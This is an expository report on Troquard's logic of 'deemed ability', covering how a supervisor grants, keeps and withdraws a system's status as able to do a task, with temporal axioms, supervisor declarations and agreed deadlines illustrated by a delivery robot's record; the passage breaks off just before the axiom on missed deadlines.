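# When a supervisor may deem an autonomous system able to perform a task

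## What a supervisor decides when deeming a system able

Deemed ability is a status that a supervisor gives to an autonomous system. A supervisor who deems a delivery robot able to bring a parcel to a certain desk by noon will send it out with parcels for that desk until the supervisor withdraws the status. Troquard (2021), in *Tracking and managing deemed abilities*, gave the idea exact logical rules. The supervisor assigns the tasks and decides what each system counts as able to do. Troquard calls the supervisor the "manager", which may be a human being, a management team or a piece of software. Examples include a porters' office that dispatches robots around a hospital and a planning program that assigns subtasks to other programs.

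The supervisor wants to know what the system can do, but decides how to treat it before knowing this, based on evidence that is usually limited and sometimes out of date.

### Ability, opportunity and permission

Ability is what a system can do, regardless of what anyone believes or records. An office worker who speaks fluent Portuguese has that ability even if nobody at the firm has noticed. A colleague who gets the calls from Lisbon because their CV lists Portuguese has been deemed able to speak it, but may not actually be able to.

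A supervisor deems a system able to produce a stated result, not able in general. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, shows why one overall verdict would be too coarse. The students' average trust in the same agent was 3.10 when it drafted e-mail and 3.95 when it made a recommendation, and their wish to approve its work first was 4.65 for the e-mail and 2.50 for the recommendation. These ratings don't reflect perceived ability alone, though, because a student may think the agent writes good e-mail and still want to see a message before it goes out, since it can't be taken back.

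Opportunity covers the outside conditions a system needs in order to use an ability on a given occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two equally good tennis players, one at the service line with a ball and racquet, the other miles from any court with neither. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the opportunity. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, quotes the philosopher Alfred Mele's example of being able to golf, but not just now, in an office too small to house a golf course. Kittle also cites J. L. Austin's observation that "he can" sometimes ascribes the ability, sometimes only the opportunity, and sometimes both. A supervisor who writes "can deliver" on a list should know which of these the entry means.

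Researchers working on this problem use "able" in different ways. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, count an agent as able to take a step only if the step belongs to that agent and present conditions enable it. By their definition, a broker still waiting for the owner's instructions is not yet able to sell. In this report's terms, the broker has the ability but lacks the opportunity.

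Kittle adds that abilities hold across different ranges of conditions, which matters a good deal for machines. "I can play tennis" normally means on a regulation court in decent weather, and the speaker makes no claim about sandstorms. Kittle imagines several people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, one only while a particular song plays, another while any music plays. Even when no music is playing and none of them has the opportunity, their abilities differ in the conditions they cover. A claim of ability is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies those conditions, and most claims leave that to common sense.

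Permission to act is separate from the ability to act. A driver whose licence expired last week drives as well as before, and someone who passed the test thirty years ago but has not driven since may hold a valid licence and have very little skill. Marino and colleagues give a commercial example, in which an owner consigns goods to a broker with instructions to sell them, and the broker's bankruptcy then ends the mandate. The broker still has the goods and can still hand them over for money, which Marino and colleagues call an "illegitimate ability". Strictly, the broker loses a legal power to transfer ownership, which they keep separate from permission, but both contrast with ability in the same way. They also describe the reverse case, in which a person has a legal right to move freely about a building but its barriers never let anyone out.

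A licence can serve as both evidence of ability and permission to act. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats a driver's licence for a self-driving car as a "certified capability", a sign that somebody has evaluated the car against a standard. To a traffic officer, the same licence is permission to be on the road. The design in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) separates these functions. It uses capability claims to describe what a software agent can do and a separate "authority lease" to set what the agent may do in a particular task. The lease lapses if either the task or the agent's capability record changes. Permission therefore depends on deemed ability in that design, which seems right. Deemed ability should not depend on permission, since cancelling a lease because the task has changed is no evidence about what the agent can do.

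### How the status comes and goes

A confirmation is an event that the supervising system counts as showing an ability, and a disconfirmation is an event that it counts as showing the lack of one. Both depend mainly on how the supervising system treats the event. Performing the task is the obvious confirmation, but Troquard also allows registrations, signed contracts and medical files of fitness as confirmations, and bans and medical files of invalidity as disconfirmations. Withdrawal is the change from being deemed able to not being deemed able, and restoration is the later return of that status.

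A lifeguard at a public pool has to pass a timed swim every June. One June the lifeguard passes, which is a confirmation. The next June the lifeguard swims with flu and fails. The pool's rules make no exception for flu, so the failure is a disconfirmation, and the lifeguard is taken off the rota, which is a withdrawal. In July the lifeguard passes a retest and is put back on the rota, which is a restoration. All of these changes were to the pool's records, and the lifeguard's ability to swim the distance may have stayed the same throughout. A different pool might have ignored the failed swim, or required three passes before putting the lifeguard back.

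### Two ways of getting it wrong

A supervisor can deem a system able when it is not, or fail to deem it able when it is. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, discuss the behaviour that follows from these errors as "misuse" and "disuse" respectively. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. The grounding caused a large loss all at once, while losses like the paper mills' build up unreported. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) has a similar example from software, in which an expensive engineer keeps doing repetitive, easily checked work that an agent could safely take over.

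How good does a system have to be, then, before a supervisor should let it act alone? *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) contains a cost formula for a whole sequence of decisions, and it becomes quite simple for a single one. Let $c_A$ be the cost when the system acts alone, $c_H$ the higher cost when a person takes over, $\lambda$ the penalty for an error and $p$ the chance that the system gets it right. Letting the system act is cheaper whenever

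$$\lambda(1-p) < c_H - c_A.$$

Suppose a person costs 5 euros more than the robot. If a mistake costs 100 euros, the robot is worth using as long as it errs less than one time in 20. If a mistake costs 10,000 euros, the limit is one time in 2,000. A robot with a given record could meet the first limit but not the second, so a supervisor who relies on an unqualified "able" has already taken some view of the stakes. The formula favors the human option because it leaves out the person's own mistakes. It also requires a value for $p$, which the supervisor does not know.

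Some writers hold that the two errors are not equally serious. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that a community health worker who rejects a correct answer from the chatbot falls back on training, supervisors and peers, so the chatbot has at worst added nothing. This argument is convincing where the fallback is decent, but weaker where there is nobody to fall back on or the fallback is slow and expensive.

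A supervisor who wrongly refuses a system may never see a reason to reconsider, because a system that gets no tasks produces no successes. Wrongful trust tends to be corrected sooner, since failures accumulate and somebody complains, but this depends on somebody noticing the failures. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a planning agent that hands part of a contract review to another agent and gets back a clean, fluent but false summary, with no crash or error message. If three agents in a chain are each right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61 per cent of the time ($0.85^3 \approx 0.61$), even though no single step looks broken.

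### Why the supervisor cannot just look

We can infer a lot about a person's abilities from a little evidence. Someone who can reverse a van into a tight space, for example, can surely park a small car. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that this kind of judgment does not carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways. Inspecting the machine rarely helps either, because users and even designers cannot readily see how it reaches its decisions. Israelsen and colleagues also point out that it is generally hard to tell whether an estimate of a system's competence is correct.

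That leaves documents, which can be wrong. In one of Troquard's scenarios, a client wants two original copies of *Robinson Crusoe*, and the manager of an online repository finds three booksellers who each list one. The manager orders from the first two. The first sends the book, but the second cannot, because it never had a copy in stock and had planned to buy one from the third, which has temporarily stopped trading. This can happen without anyone lying. Mittal makes the general point by distinguishing an agent's actual reliability on a class of tasks from the capability its provider advertises. The caller sees only the advertised capability, which is just a yes or no in current protocols for connecting agents.

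Testing helps a supervisor judge whether a system is able, but the results can become outdated. A provider can replace the model behind an agent without updating its advertisement, which Mittal calls drift. The task can also grow. Mittal imagines an agent that summarises contract clauses well up to roughly eight thousand tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word) and less well after that. The surroundings can change too. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, warn that every autonomous system has limits to how far it can adapt, that its designers may not know those limits in advance, and that it may not work at all beyond them. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, add that even cautious developers can overestimate a system's competence after early tests. A supervisor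 therefore needs a rule for revising the status as well as one for granting it.

### The robot's record

In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot arrives at an office building with documents in which its manufacturer states that it can deliver to a third-floor office by noon. The robot is allowed to go wherever it needs to in the building, so permission is not an issue.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
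| 1 to 10 | The robot delivers to the third-floor office by noon each day |
| 11 | The lift is out of order and the robot misses noon |
| 12 | The robot delivers by noon |
| 13 | The robot receives a software update; it has made no delivery since |

What should the supervisor hold on days 1, 11, 12 and 13?

On the morning of day 1, the supervisor has only the documents. These may be enough to deem the robot able, or the robot may first have to make a delivery. In that case, someone must be willing to send it out before it counts as able.

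On day 11 the robot failed for a known outside reason, the lack of a working lift. How to judge that failure depends largely on whether the manufacturer's claim assumed a working lift, so Kittle's point about conditions applies here. The robot can be seen as lacking only the opportunity, much like the tennis player without a racquet. However, the stated result was a parcel on the third floor by noon, in this building, with this lift, and the robot did not achieve it.

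According to the record, somebody sent the robot out on the morning of day 12, so either it was still deemed able after day 11 or the supervisor let it try without that status. If the supervisor had withdrawn the status, one delivery might or might not be enough to restore it.

On day 13 nothing has gone wrong. The robot has eleven successes to its name, and all of them belong to the old software.

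Researchers give five kinds of answer to this question. Troquard uses a record of events and the supervisor's own decisions. Users of Alternating-time Temporal Logic, a formalism for reasoning about what interacting agents can achieve, use a model of the system to check whether it has a strategy that guarantees the result. In *Evidence-Based Trust*, Wang and Singh calculate a degree of evidence from successes and failures. Basich and colleagues look for the right level of supervision, meaning how much human involvement each action still requires. Israelsen and colleagues have the system itself estimate whether it will succeed.

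## Ability as a standing record of successes and failures

A supervisor can apply the core of Troquard's rule with a log of every confirmation and disconfirmation, without inspecting the robot's internals or counting entries. To find out whether a robot is deemed able to deliver to the third floor, the supervisor checks the latest entry for that robot and that task. The robot is deemed able if the entry is a confirmation, and not deemed able if it is a disconfirmation or if there is no entry.

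Troquard starts from five principles:

1. A system is deemed able to bring about a result whenever the present situation confirms that ability.
2. A system is not deemed able whenever the present situation disconfirms the ability.
3. A system that is deemed able stays so unless and until a disconfirmation occurs.
4. A system that is not deemed able stays so unless and until a confirmation occurs.
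5. A system is deemed able only on the strength of a confirmation, which either is happening now or happened earlier, with the status unbroken ever since.

Principles 3 and 4 make both verdicts equally persistent. Principle 5 treats them differently, always requiring a reason in the record to deem a system able but none to withhold that status. A newly arrived system therefore starts without it.

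The principles leave the choice of evidence to the designer of the supervising system. Troquard sees this as an advantage because the designer can proceed without first settling what an ability is.

### The axioms

Let $G$ be a system, or a group of systems, and let $\phi$ be a result, such as "the parcel is on the third-floor desk and noon has not passed". The logic has three operators:

- $\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi$ means that $G$ is deemed able to bring about $\phi$.
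- $\mathrm{CONF}_G\,\phi$ means that the present situation confirms this ability.
- $\mathrm{DISC}_G\,\phi$ means that the present situation disconfirms it.

Two axioms cover a single instant:

$$\mathrm{CONF}_G\,\phi \to \mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi \qquad \text{(sc1)}$$

$$\mathrm{DISC}_G\,\phi \to \neg\,\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi \qquad \text{(sc2)}$$

It follows that nothing can be confirmed and disconfirmed at once. If $\mathrm{CONF}_G\,\phi$ and $\mathrm{DISC}_G\,\phi$ both held at some instant, $G$ would be deemed able by sc1 and not deemed able by sc2, which is a contradiction. If a robot passes a test at the same moment it is banned from the task, the designer has to decide which event counts, because the logic has no rule for choosing between them.

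Apart from ordinary propositional logic, the only other rules at this level allow a result to be replaced with a logically equivalent one. For example, a parcel that arrives by noon has also arrived by one o'clock, but the two results are not equivalent, so a robot deemed able to deliver by noon is not automatically deemed able to deliver by one. Similarly, a robot deemed able to carry a parcel and deemed able to carry coffee is not automatically deemed able to carry both together. Troquard deliberately leaves out a rule for combining confirmations, to give designers more freedom. A designer who wants such inferences has to add them.

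The two axioms still allow a supervisor to deem a robot able without any confirmation, and they don't constrain how that status changes afterward. To add such constraints, the logic needs a way to represent time, which Troquard treats as a line of instants without branches.

The ordinary "until", written $\phi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$, is true now if $\psi$ is true at some later instant and $\phi$ is true at every instant in between. If a museum is open until six in this sense, six o'clock has to come. "Weak until", written $\phi\,\mathcal{W}\,\psi$, also covers cases like a contract that runs until one party cancels, which may never happen. It is true if $\phi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$ is true or if $\phi$ is true at every later instant. "Since", written $\phi\,\mathcal{S}\,\psi$, is true now if $\psi$ was true at some earlier instant and $\phi$ has been true at every instant between then and now.

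With these operators, principles 3, 4 and 5 become axioms:

$$\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi \to (\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi)\,\mathcal{W}\,(\mathrm{DISC}_G\,\phi) \qquad \text{(lbda1)}$$

$$\neg\,\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi \to (\neg\,\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi)\,\mathcal{W}\,(\mathrm{CONF}_G\,\phi) \qquad \text{(lbda2)}$$

$$\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi \to \mathrm{CONF}_G\,\phi \,\vee\, \big((\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi)\,\mathcal{S}\,(\mathrm{CONF}_G\,\phi)\big) \qquad \text{(lbda3)}$$

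The ordinary "until" would have absurd results in the two axioms about the future. In lbda1, it would mean that a robot could be deemed able only if its ability would later be disconfirmed. In lbda2, it would mean that any toaster not currently deemed able to deliver parcels would later be confirmed able to do so.

The axiom about the past, by contrast, needs a "since" that guarantees a starting event. Without lbda3, the other axioms would allow a robot with an empty record to be deemed able at every instant in history.

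By Troquard's Proposition 4, $G$ is never deemed able to bring about $\phi$ over a whole history if and only if no confirmation of that ability ever occurs. By sc1, a confirmation at any instant makes $G$ deemed able at that instant, so if $G$ is never deemed able, there are no confirmations. Conversely, lbda3 requires a confirmation at or before any instant at which $G$ is deemed able, so if there are no confirmations, $G$ is never deemed able.

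The clerk's method also follows from the axioms. $\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi$ holds at an instant $t$ exactly when a confirmation occurred at some instant $s$, no later than $t$, and no disconfirmation has occurred after $s$ up to and including $t$. If $G$ is deemed able at $t$, then by lbda3 there was a confirmation at some such $s$, and $G$ has kept the status since. No disconfirmation can have occurred in that time, because by sc2 it would have ended the status. Conversely, a confirmation at $s$ gives $G$ the status by sc1, and by lbda1 $G$ keeps it until a disconfirmation occurs. The number of successes therefore makes no difference, and a system with ten thousand successes followed by one disconfirmation has the same status as a system with one success followed by one disconfirmation.

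### What is proved about the logic

A logic is sound if every formula its axioms prove is true in all the models it is meant to describe, and complete if its axioms prove every formula that is true in all those models. Troquard shows that the single-instant part of the logic is sound and complete. A general theorem of Finger and Gabbay about adding time to a logic implies that this part remains sound and complete when combined with the logic of "until" and "since". Troquard proves only soundness for the full logic, which includes lbda1, lbda2 and lbda3.

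The philosopher Dag Elgesem's logic of action and ability, which Troquard builds on, had a gap of this kind. Governatori and Rotolo (2005), in *On the Axiomatisation of Elgesem's Logic of Agency and Ability*, showed that nobody is able to bring about the impossible in any of Elgesem's models, but that his axioms could not prove this. They repaired the logic by adding that statement as an axiom.

A supervisor who only wants to look up a robot's status doesn't need completeness, because the clerk's method works on any given record. Completeness matters to an engineer who wants a program to prove that a property holds for every possible record. If the program finds no proof, the engineer can't yet conclude that the property fails for some record.

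Another limit of the language, which Troquard acknowledges, is that temporal operators can appear outside CAN but never inside it. The language therefore cannot express that a system is deemed able to deliver a parcel and then come back with a signature, though many real tasks have this form.

### How actions become evidence

Nothing so far restricts what counts as a confirmation. To tie the record to what systems do, Troquard borrows an operator from an older family of logics, in which $E_G\,\phi$ means that $G$ brings it about that $\phi$. The operator has three axioms. Whatever $G$ brings about is true. If $G$ brings about two results at the same instant, $G$ brings about both together. And $G$ never brings about a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens. Governatori and Rotolo illustrate the last axiom by quoting an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, in which the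 President of the United States has the power to destroy Moscow, but no power to bring it about that Moscow either is or is not destroyed.

The axiom about tautologies also explains why, in these logics, bringing about a combination of results does not imply bringing about each part. Any result $\phi$ is equivalent to "$\phi$ and a tautology", so if the implication held, anyone who brought about any result would also bring about a tautology, which the axiom forbids.

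Success counts as evidence through a simple axiom:

$$E_G\,\phi \to \mathrm{CONF}_G\,\phi \qquad \text{(b4)}$$

A more general version covers groups:

$$E_{G_1}\phi \wedge E_{G_2}\psi \to \mathrm{CONF}_{G_1\cup G_2}(\phi\wedge\psi) \qquad \text{(b5)}$$

If one hospital robot brings a blood sample to the laboratory at the same moment as another brings the patient's file, then under b5 the pair is now deemed able to get both there together, even if neither robot was aware of the other. Troquard (2012) explains in *Coalitional Agency and Evidence-Based Ability* that this is useful because a supervising system can then propose teams for complex jobs that no group has yet done as a team.

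The two successes must be simultaneous, because only then do they show that the actions don't interfere with each other. If John turns the light on and Mary turns it off an hour later, it doesn't follow that together they can have it both on and off at once. For the same reason, the supervisor can't combine abilities just because they are already on the list. *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of "bringing-it-about"* (Troquard, 2014) gives an example in which Ann can turn the lights on and Bill can turn them off. If their abilities combined automatically, the pair would be able to have the lights on and off at once, which is impossible, and the only way to avoid this would be to deny that Bill can turn them off.

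Failure enters the record through attempts. Let $\mathrm{Att}_G\,\phi$ mean that $G$ attempts to bring about $\phi$. Then:

$$\mathrm{Att}_G\,\phi \wedge \neg E_G\,\phi \to \mathrm{DISC}_G\,\phi \qquad \text{(b7)}$$

Mere inactivity is therefore harmless. A robot that spends a week in a cupboard keeps whatever status it had.

Together, b5 and b7 imply that if the two hospital robots attempt the joint delivery as a pair, and each brings about its half at the same instant, then the pair brings about the joint delivery. By b5, that instant is a confirmation for the pair. If the pair had not brought about the delivery, b7 would make the same instant a disconfirmation, and no instant can be both. Troquard suggested nearly the same principle in 2014 as an optional axiom, with a shared objective in place of an attempt.

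A member's failure does not, however, change the status of its groups. If the robot that carries blood samples later fails on its own, it loses its own status, but the pair keeps its joint status until the pair itself fails or the supervisor steps in. A careful designer would probably want to add a rule for this case.

### The life cycle, applied to the robot

Troquard describes a cycle of six steps, and the delivery robot's record includes all six. For now, each day counts as a single instant.

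1. Before day 1 the robot is not deemed able to deliver to the third floor by noon. By lbda2 it stays that way until a confirmation occurs.
2. On day 1 it makes the delivery, which is a confirmation by b4. (Troquard states this step for groups, using b5.)
3. By sc1 it is now deemed able.
4. By lbda1 it keeps the status from day 2 to day 10. The nine further successes change nothing.
5. On day 11 it tries and misses noon, which is a disconfirmation by b7.
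6. By sc2 it is no longer deemed able, and the cycle returns to its start.

The delivery on day 12 is a new confirmation, so the robot is deemed able again. The software update on day 13 is neither a success nor a failed attempt, so the robot is still deemed able, even though the updated program has never delivered anything. The core logic permits a designer to count every update as a disconfirmation instead.

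If actions are the only evidence of ability, a supervisor cannot require the robot to be deemed able before assigning it the work, because it is not deemed able on the mornings of days 1 and 12. In practice, a supervisor would avoid this problem by declaring the robot able based on its documents, which Troquard also allows.

The broken lift on day 11 makes no difference, because b7 does not mention opportunity. This does not quite fit Troquard's own account of what the logic captures.

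### Does one success prove an ability?

Philosophers disagree about how much a single success shows, and this disagreement underlies b4. In *Agents' abilities*, Mele (2003) distinguishes three kinds of practical ability. The weakest is simple ability, which an agent has whenever it does the thing, even by accident. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able, in this sense, to roll a six. A stronger kind is the ability to do something intentionally, which takes some control over the outcome. The strongest is a more reliable ability, which Mele associates with promising to do the thing.

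Troquard says that b4 records simple ability. The temporal axioms then extend it over time, and Troquard compares the result to what Mele calls a general practical ability, which needs no present opportunity. The comparison holds as long as the agent does not attempt the task. Mele, sitting in his office, is still deemed able to golf. But if he tried to play a round there and failed, he would lose that status under b7 because he had no golf course, much as the robot loses its status because it has no lift.

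A supervisor who assigns tasks would presumably want a system's ability to be reliable enough to support a promise that the task will be done. The ability b4 describes is more like the ability to roll a six, where success is possible but can't be promised.

Elgesem argues that a single success shows that the agent was able to succeed on that occasion. His example is Bob Beamon, who jumped 8.90 metres in the long jump at the 1968 Olympics. Beamon was probably not aiming at that exact distance, and it would not matter if he never repeated it. He controlled his jump and went that far, so it would be odd to deny that he was able to do so that day. Anyone who accepts this accepts that doing something implies being able to do it. All the logics of action and ability surveyed in *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) share this principle.

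Kenny has a more demanding idea of ability. As Herzig and colleagues describe it, someone is able to do something if they usually succeed when they try under normal conditions. An expert darts player is able to hit the bullseye in this sense, but a layman who hits it once is not, so a single success does not prove ability. Herzig and colleagues add that nobody had yet found a satisfying way to capture this sense in a formal logic.

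The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stretches of time. Beamon's jump establishes what he could do at that moment, and Elgesem's logic, which has no notion of before or after, supports no conclusion beyond that. A supervisor wants to know what a system will be able to do later. The axiom lbda1 extends a judgement of ability into the future, so Kenny's objection applies to b4 combined with lbda1 rather than to b4 alone. Under those two axioms, Beamon would still be deemed able to jump 8.90 metres the next morning, and every morning after that until a disconfirmation.

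Under b7, only a failed attempt at 8.90 metres counts against him, and an ordinary jump of eight metres is not such an attempt, so he might have to wait a long time for a failure that counts. In this logic, an accidental success counts as evidence, but falling short of a result counts only if that result was attempted. A lucky result therefore stays on the list permanently if nobody aims at it again.

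A success is also stronger evidence of ability when luck is less likely to have produced it. Kittle quotes a doctor who was shocked to hear that a patient with badly crippled hands could write. The patient's husband had found a note that she had typed with a pointing device on a special computer. One note is enough to show that she can write, because nobody produces a readable message by luck. The layman's bullseye is weak evidence because anyone who throws enough darts will hit one. The robot is also unlikely to get a parcel to the right desk by noon through luck, so its first delivery is good evidence that it can find its way. But that delivery is very poor evidence that the robot will fail less than one time in 20, which a supervisor may need to know.

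Elgesem's example of a lion in a zoo shows the opposite problem. The lion is clearly able to catch zebras but never gets the chance. By Proposition 4, a lion with no confirmation in its record is never deemed able to catch anything. Deemed ability is supposed to follow the evidence, so this is no objection to the logic as an account of it. But a supervisor who accepts only performances as evidence will overlook every ability that nobody has yet asked the system to use.

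### Attempts that are still under way

The cycle worked because each day was a single instant, so the attempt and its outcome coincided. Suppose the supervising system works in minutes, and the robot leaves the post room at 9:00 and reaches the third floor at 9:06. At 9:03 it is attempting to deliver the parcel and has not yet delivered it. That meets the condition in b7, so 9:03 is a disconfirmation, as is every other minute of the trip before the parcel arrives. The robot loses its status when it sets out and regains it on arrival. A dispatching program that checked the list at 9:03 would find that a working robot, halfway through a routine delivery, was not deemed able to make it.

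A designer could avoid this by letting $\mathrm{Att}_G\,\phi$ hold only at the instant when an attempt ends. The logic allows this, since its only rule for attempts is that equivalent results are interchangeable. But then the designer has to say when an attempt ends, and some attempts never end by themselves. A robot that waits at a broken lift, pressing the button every ten seconds, is still trying, so on this reading it would keep its status all night. A deadline solves both problems, because an attempt still under way counts as a failure only when the time is up. Troquard uses deadlines for tasks that the supervisor and the system have agreed on, but b7 has no deadline.

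### How many events should it take?

Troquard concedes that, in the examples worked out so far, a single success creates a deemed ability and a single failure ends it. More realistic rules would create and end deemed abilities more slowly, and he thinks they would be easy to write.

For small numbers they are. Let $s$ stand for a success, $E_G\,\phi$, and $f$ for a failed attempt, $\mathrm{Att}_G\,\phi \wedge \neg E_G\,\phi$. A designer who wants three successes with no failure in between can replace b4 with

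$$s \wedge \big(\neg f\;\mathcal{S}\;(s \wedge (\neg f\;\mathcal{S}\;s))\big) \to \mathrm{CONF}_G\,\phi.$$

The five core axioms stay as they are. Only the definition of a confirmation changes, and the designer can slow down disconfirmations in the same way. The choice makes a large difference to the delivery robot:

| Successes in a row to confirm | Failures in a row to disconfirm | End of day 1 | End of day 11 | End of day 12 and on day 13 |
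|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Deemed able | Not deemed able | Deemed able |
| 3 | 1 | Not deemed able | Not deemed able | Not deemed able |
| 1 | 2 | Deemed able | Deemed able | Deemed able |

If it takes three successes to confirm the robot's ability and one failure to disconfirm it, the robot is deemed able on day 3, loses that status when it misses a delivery on day 11, and still lacks it on day 13 despite eleven successes in twelve attempts. If it takes one success to confirm and two failures to disconfirm, the missed delivery does not change the robot's status.

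This language cannot express a rule about the success rate over the whole record, such as "nine attempts in ten so far", because it cannot compare two totals that grow without limit. Troquard suggests that a later version of the logic could include numerical thresholds, set separately for each application. He expects it to be difficult to decide how much evidence is enough, and doubts that any one answer is right for every application.

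A threshold would still produce a yes or a no. In 2014 Troquard listed three ways the keeper of such a record might respond to a failure: delete the entry, ignore the failure, or flag the entry and keep it until there is more evidence of inability. The later logic can represent the first two, since the designer either counts the failure as a disconfirmation or does not, but it cannot represent a flag because CAN has no value between able and not able. A designer who wants a flag has to add a separate marker for doubt.

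## The supervisor's declarations, agreed tasks and missed deadlines

So far the delivery robot has gained and lost its status only through its deliveries. In Troquard's second example, a supervisor can also change the status by declaration. The supervisor also agrees on tasks with deadlines, and missing a deadline counts against a system. Troquard observes that wherever people are involved, managers keep some way of departing from a system's written rules. The new axioms represent those departures in the logic.

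### Declarations as evidence

Let $m$ be the supervisor. Two axioms turn the supervisor's decisions into evidence:

$$E_{\{m\}}\,\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi \to \mathrm{CONF}_G\,\phi \qquad \text{(t1)}$$

$$E_{\{m\}}\,\neg\mathrm{CAN}_G\,\phi \to \mathrm{DISC}_G\,\phi \qquad \text{(t2)}$$

The supervisor confirms a system's ability by bringing it about that the system is deemed able, and disconfirms it by bringing it about that the system is not deemed able. In Troquard's online repository, for example, a vinyl record shop tells the manager that it has received a few original copies of *The Freewheelin' Bob Dylan*. The message alone changes nothing, but once the manager approves the listing, the shop is deemed able to sell the album, even if it has never sold a copy.

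From then on, this ability counts under the core axioms the same as one the shop has shown in practice, even if the reason for the declaration no longer exists.

The best argument for giving supervisors this power is that they often have information from outside the system. Suppose a bookseller with 400 titles on the list goes out of business. The logic tracks the ability to sell each title separately, so if only failures counted, removing all the entries could take 400 failed sales. A manager who hears about the closure can withdraw them all immediately. The argument is stronger when failures are dangerous. If a manufacturer warns that a robot's brakes may fail, the supervisor should be able to take the robot off the list before an accident happens.

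A concern with t1 is that it requires only the supervisor's declaration, so a system could be deemed able to perform a task it cannot perform. For example, if a manager declared a toaster able to deliver parcels, it would at once be deemed able to deliver them.

### What a declaration changes

Logicians who study institutional power, the capacity to change the official standing of a person or thing by acting in a certain role, have an answer to this worry. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, divide facts into physical and institutional ones. An agent can change physical facts directly, but can change an institutional fact only through an act that *counts as* changing it, and the act counts only if the agent holds the right role. A priest's gestures at a wedding count as marrying the couple, but the same gestures by a guest do not.

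Ability is a physical fact in this logic. Someone who grabs John's arm takes away his ability to raise it, but no announcement could do that. Herzig and colleagues give the example of farmers who pump water from basins near a town. When a policeman puts up a prohibition sign at one basin, this counts as withdrawing everyone's permission to pump there, but any farmer whose field is connected to that basin is still able to pump.

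They do not discuss deemed ability, but it clearly belongs with the institutional facts. The manager's entry in the list counts as changing a status because the manager makes it, and t1 and t2 mention no one else. Declaring the toaster able to deliver parcels therefore changes its status, but does not make it any more able to deliver them.

The philosopher John Searle holds that institutional facts are created by declarations, speech acts that change something by being made. Tieffenbach, who examines Searle's arguments for this view, stresses that a declaration has an external side as well as a psychological one. A manager who privately concludes that the record shop is reliable has therefore not created an institutional fact. *Anchoring Distributed Agency (2018)* distinguishes the power to turn a belief into an institutional fact from the power to record that fact. Troquard's manager does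 both with a single entry, so the logic cannot represent a decision that the manager announced but forgot to enter.

Marino and colleagues prove more generally that changing the rules about agents' powers and duties does not change what the agents are able to do across all the situations a physical process can reach (Lemma 1). They model the process as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens stand for resources, such as the goods a broker is to sell, and each event uses up some tokens and produces others. The rules are separate from the net and switch powers and duties on and off as events occur. To prove the lemma, they take any sequence of events that the net allows and update the powers and duties after each event. No rule can block an event, so the sequence remains possible under every set of rules.

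The lemma concerns what agents could do, but an agent's status still affects which tasks it gets. A robot wrongly taken off the list gets no work that could show the mistake.

The distinction between status and ability therefore addresses only part of the worry, since the supervisor can still make careless declarations. A designer could limit the power to declare. *Overlaying Governance (2026)* describes several limits on the authority a person delegates to an AI agent, including conditions, expiry dates and a requirement that several people approve. The approval requirement is easy to add to t1 and t2, because the operator $E$ already applies to groups. If $\{m_1, m_2\}$ replaced $\{m\}$, only a joint declaration by two managers would count.

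### Agreed tasks

Let $\mathrm{TASK}_G(\phi,\psi)$ mean that $G$ has the task of bringing about $\phi$ before $\psi$ holds. Here $\phi$ is the objective, such as "the client has the book", and $\psi$ is the deadline, such as "it is noon on Friday". $\mathrm{AGREE}_G(\phi,\psi)$ means that the supervisor and $G$ are now concluding an agreement on that task. Four axioms describe how a task begins, continues and ends:

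$$\mathrm{AGREE}_G(\phi,\psi) \leftrightarrow E_{\{m\}\cup G}\,\mathrm{TASK}_G(\phi,\psi) \qquad \text{(t4)}$$

$$\mathrm{TASK}_G(\phi,\psi) \to \mathrm{AGREE}_G(\phi,\psi) \vee \big(\mathrm{TASK}_G(\phi,\psi)\,\mathcal{S}\,\mathrm{AGREE}_G(\phi,\psi)\big) \qquad \text{(t5)}$$

$$\mathrm{TASK}_G(\phi,\psi) \to \mathrm{TASK}_G(\phi,\psi)\,\mathcal{W}\,(\psi \vee E_G\,\phi) \qquad \text{(t6)}$$

$$(\psi \vee E_G\,\phi) \to \neg\,\mathrm{TASK}_G(\phi,\psi) \qquad \text{(t3)}$$

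By t4, an agreement is a joint act in which the supervisor and the system create the task. Whatever anyone brings about is true, so the task exists from the moment of the agreement. By t5, every task originates in an agreement, so the supervisor cannot impose one. By t6, the task continues at least until the deadline arrives or $G$ brings about the objective, and by t3 it ends when either happens.

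Under these axioms, the two sides cannot cancel a task, even if both want to. If a client cancels an order on Wednesday, the bookseller still has the task on Thursday. They cannot postpone the deadline either, because agreeing on a later one creates a second task and leaves the first in place.

Marino and colleagues describe a similar problem. In their example, a creditor seizes a broker's goods before the broker can sell them, so the broker still has a duty to sell but has nothing left to sell. They call this an "ungrounded duty" and recommend fixing the design by adding a rule that ends the duty. A designer could do the same in Troquard's logic by adding cancellation to t3 and t6 as another way for a task to end.

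### What a missed deadline does

The last axiom makes a missed deadline count as evidence:

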